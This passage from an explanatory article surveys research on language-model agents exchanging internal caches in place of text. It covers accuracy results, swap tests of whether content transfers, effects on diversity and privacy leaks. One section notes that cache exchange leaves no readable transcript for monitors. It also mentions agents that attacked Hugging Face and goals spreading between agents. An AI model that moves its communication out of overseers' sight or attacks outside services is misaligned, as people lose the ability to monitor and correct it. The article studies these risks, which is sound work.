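Fu and colleagues paired the same small receiver with Qwen3-4B, a stronger sharer with more knowledge to pass on, and also tried a more complex fuser. The table shows their results averaged over the four tests.

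| Method | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 37.0% | 0.19 seconds |
| Text from the large model | 44.6% | 1.10 seconds |
| Cache-to-Cache | 51.4% | 0.27 seconds |
| Cache-to-Cache, complex fuser | 68.7% | 0.21 seconds |
| Large model alone | 76.6% | 0.24 seconds |

The complex fuser closed most of the gap between the two models. But the large model has to read every question anyway, and letting it answer directly was more accurate and took about the same time. Exchanging caches makes more sense when each model has something the other lacks, such as a private document or a special skill.

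Several successors address such cases. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, point out that Cache-to-Cache translates token by token, so both models must have the same text. Their adapter sends a summary of what the receiver hasn't read. In early experiments, it ran 8.5 times as fast as exchanging text when the contexts differed. When the contexts were the same, a 13 MB version could be more accurate than Cache-to-Cache's 956 MB fuser. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) also translates between models that hold different pieces of evidence.

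Other work reduces the amount of data sent. LatentMAS sends the cache from every layer, while *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends it from a single layer chosen for the task. The basic restriction on compatibility remains. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of a model can share caches directly, but different models generally need a trained translation between them.

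### Testing whether the receiver uses the content

A team may score higher after exchanging caches even if the agents communicate nothing about the question. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this in LatentMAS by replacing the sender's cache with one it had produced for a different question. If the receiver relies on what the sender worked out about the original question, the swap should lower the receiver's accuracy.

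In one test, only the sender saw a list that paired four made-up names with four made-up words, and the receiver had to identify which name went with a given word. With the cache of the correct list, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 trials correctly. With the cache of a list that couldn't answer the question, it was right 24% of the time, about the same as guessing. This shows that caches can carry facts between models reliably. When Cheng and colleagues swapped in the cache of a different list, the receiver gave the answer that fitted the wrong list about 64% of the time, so caches can also carry false information.

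Ordinary benchmarks gave a very different result. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% with either the right cache or another question's. In all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the difference was small enough to rule out an effect of 2.8 points, the average advantage over text that Zou and colleagues reported. One combination showed a gain of 1.5 points from the right cache. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the right cache had no detectable advantage, but the data were too imprecise to rule out a 2.8-point advantage.

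Having some cache could still matter. On medical questions, Qwen3-8B's score fell 14.7 points when every number in the cache was replaced with zero, but only 0.4 points when the cache came from another question. This may be because the other question's cache still contains the team's instructions and examples of how to approach a medical question. Cheng and colleagues did not compare caches with text, so their results don't show that a team exchanging text would have done better.

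*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) used a similar swap and found that the content helped more in some cases. On a set of harder mathematics problems, LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points. With another problem's cache, the gain was 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 depended on having the right cache. On school mathematics, accuracy with the right cache was 5.2 points higher than with another problem's for the 4-billion-weight model, but 2.3 points lower for the 8-billion one. The school mathematics tests used only 100 and 60 questions, so the second difference may be due to chance.

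Cheng and colleagues also gave the name-and-word test to two other systems. KVComm, which passed the cache from 11 of the model's 36 layers, was right 31.6% of the time with the right cache and 22.6% with the wrong one. For Cache-to-Cache's released fuser, the figures were 23.0% and 22.7%, so the researchers detected no transfer. Cache-to-Cache assumes that both models read the same text, so it wasn't designed for this test. The result doesn't contradict Cache-to-Cache's accuracy gains, but it means a method can improve scores without being able to pass on a private fact.

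### Effects on diversity

By design, averaging gradients leaves all the copies with the same weights after each update, whatever data each one processed. The copies share any mistakes as well as what they learned, so a vote among them would probably add little, as with the ten copies in the prediction market.

The likely effect of exchanging caches is less clear. A receiver that uses another model's cache may also adopt that model's misreading of a question. Fu and colleagues describe cases where the sharer's cache led the receiver to a wrong answer. With the complex fuser and Qwen3-4B as the sharer, the receiver correctly answered 72% of the questions that the sharer could answer, compared with 51% for a sharer closer to the receiver's own ability. This suggests that the receiver's answers became more like those of a strong sharer. It doesn't show whether the models' errors became more correlated,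 which would require comparing their wrong answers before and after the exchange.

The need for compatible models could reduce diversity further. *Agent Primitives* (2026) limits its experiments to agents that use the same model because their caches are then directly compatible. A company that wanted the speed of cache exchange would have a reason to use one model for every agent in a team, which would make shared errors more likely even before the agents exchanged anything.

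The simplest protection against influence, collecting each agent's answer before any discussion, also doesn't fit LatentMAS well. In its sequential version, every agent after the first starts with the previous agent's cache, and only the last one writes an answer. Developers would have to run the agents separately to get independent answers, which would reduce LatentMAS's efficiency gains somewhat.

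Goals that spread between agents might also last longer when passed on as copied caches. In *Mind Viruses*, ideologies often weakened because agents retold them in their own words, whereas a copied cache contains the model's internal state from reading the original text. But the copy disappears at the end of the session unless software saves the cache or an agent writes the goal to a file. This is a prediction based on how the systems work, since neither audit tested a self-spreading goal.

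### What people could still read

Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face because the agents had left tens of thousands of written messages. If the agents had exchanged caches instead, neither investigators nor a monitor that searches for suspicious phrases would have had those messages to search. Cheng and colleagues note that a cache leaves "no directly human-readable transcript".

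Some methods partly make up for the lack of readable messages. Zou and colleagues added a debug mode to LatentMAS that converts latent thoughts into text. This could help developers find errors, but only if the text accurately describes how the latent thoughts affect the receiver. Operators can also keep the text that the sender read and run the sender again, which would show what information it had, though not necessarily what it concluded. *HyLaT* (2026) combines written messages with latent ones, which keeps part of the exchange readable. Liu recommends text wherever people need to check the work, and internal states for intermediate steps between closely connected agents.

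Fu and colleagues suggest that caches could protect privacy because no explicit text changes hands, but the receiver in the name-and-word test recovered the sender's private list perfectly. Deleting the private part of a cache may not prevent leaks. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues had a model read some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the part of the cache that belonged to the examples. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% without any examples and 63.4% when that part of the cache was kept. The question's keys and values had evidently kept most of the benefit of the examples, and they might keep confidential details in the same way.

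### Use outside research

Sharing gradients is standard in training large models, but it happens before a model is released. The cache-exchange results come from research prototypes that use open models with at most 14 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. These results aren't evidence that any deployed product uses caches as messages. A company that runs its own models could exchange caches internally without outsiders noticing.

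Software that serves models to many users can also reuse caches to save computation. If two agents have the same 50-page manual in their contexts, the software can process it once and use the result for both. This is easy to confuse with communication, but Liu treats it separately because neither agent receives anything that wasn't already in its context.

Exchange between companies is also harder because both sides need access to their models' internals. Customers who use a model through a text interface don't have that access, and A2A doesn't provide it. Any early use is therefore more likely among agents that one company runs on its own machines.
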